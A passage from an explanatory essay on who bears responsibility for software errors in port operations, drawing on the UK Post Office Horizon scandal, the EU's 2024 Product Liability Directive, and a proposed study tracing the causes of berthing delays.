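The UK Post Office scandal shows the danger of courts accepting computer records too readily. From 1999, the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the company now called Fujitsu. Horizon showed money missing from many branches. The Post Office blamed the subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, and made many of them repay the supposed losses. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and some went to prison.

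In December 2019, after 555 claimants sued the Post Office, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more.

People had relied on the records to decide who was responsible and had reached the wrong conclusion. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of the evidence of Horizon's faults, so a subpostmaster who insisted that the figures were wrong had little chance of proving it. The UK government asked for views on changing the presumption in January 2025.

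Horizon was an accounting system, not AI, and a terminal planner is unlikely to be imprisoned over a berthing decision. But she could be in a similar position if her employer disciplined her based on a log that only the software supplier could examine. To protect her, the terminal would give her access to the records behind any accusation, and the supplier would have to disclose known faults. The system would also keep a separate record of every change to the log, including changes by the supplier's engineers.

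### The EU's new liability rules

From December 2026, EU law will make it easier for an injured person to claim against a software company. The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces rules from 1985. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the directive applies to products that suppliers place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. EU countries must write it into national law by the same date.

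The directive expressly treats software as a product, even if the customer uses it over the internet. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the company was careless. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

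If Harnmouth's program put two incompatible cargoes side by side and the resulting fire burned a dockworker, he could claim compensation from the software company without knowing how its model works. The company could not reduce what it owed him by pointing out that the planner had approved the plan, though it might later try to recover some of the money from the terminal. This deals with the problem of many hands for the victim, who would not have to divide the blame before being paid.

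The directive doesn't help everyone who loses money because of a bad plan.

| Claimant | Loss | Covered if a defect caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dockworker | Burns and the wages he loses while recovering | Yes |
| Neighbour | A private car destroyed in the fire | Yes |
| Self-employed haulier | A lorry used only for work, destroyed in the fire | No |
| Self-employed haulier | A day's income lost because the Birch was late | No |
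| Company that owns the Birch | Fuel and crew costs for 22 hours | No |

Only natural persons (people, not companies) have the right to compensation, and the damage must be death, injury, harm to property or the loss of data. The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Financial losses count if they follow from damage that the directive covers, as the dockworker's lost wages do. Under the directive's introductory text, other financial losses, known as pure economic loss, should not by themselves trigger liability. Losses from delay are usually of this kind, so the owner of the Birch would have to rely on contracts or national law.

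It is also unclear how the directive would treat the data platform. Information itself is not a product, so a wrong arrival time is probably not a defective product. But a digital service can count as part of a product that needs it to work. The directive's example is traffic data for a navigation system, and live arrival data for a berth program looks similar. Much would depend on whether the software company supplied the data or agreed to its use.

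A separate proposal on AI liability would have made it easier to prove negligence claims involving AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Claims against a port that used a sound program badly will therefore fall mainly under national law. The new directive does not apply to programs that ports already use, unless a later modification is substantial enough to make them new products.

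### A tracing exercise

Ports could use past delays to test whether they can trace responsibility, rather than wait for a serious accident. Five ports could choose 60 delays of more than 12 hours. Two teams of investigators would work separately on each delay, using only the records the organisations would hand over in a real dispute. Each team would have two weeks to try to establish what data the program received, which version ran, what the planner saw and which corrections would have prevented the delay.

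The researchers would measure how many delays the teams could reconstruct and how often they agreed on the causes. Because two teams can agree on the wrong cause if they trust the same faulty log, they would also investigate 20 simulated delays with known causes, including some in which the log was wrong. If the teams reconstructed all 60 real delays, the true failure rate for similar delays at those ports would probably be below 5 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

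The results could also show which account of lost responsibility fits ports best. If the evidence existed but was scattered among companies that would not share it, the difficulty would be Thompson's problem of many hands, and better contracts could solve much of it. Matthias's gap would fit better if the teams had complete records but still concluded that nobody could have foreseen or prevented the model's error. To test Elish's account, the researchers would compare the teams' conclusions with what the port decided at the time. If ports had usually blamed the planner for mistakes that began with somebody else's data, they would have reason to change how they investigate errors.

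Only courts can settle some questions. An injury claim against a supplier of port software under the new directive would test whether disclosure produces records that an outsider can understand, and whether live arrival data counts as part of the product. A prosecution of a port executive who had relied on a supplier's reports would test how far the reasoning in the Auckland case extends to software. A dispute like the one over the Birch is less likely to set a precedent, because shipping companies often settle such claims or take them to private arbitration. Arbitrators could still publish anonymized summaries of which evidence was missing.
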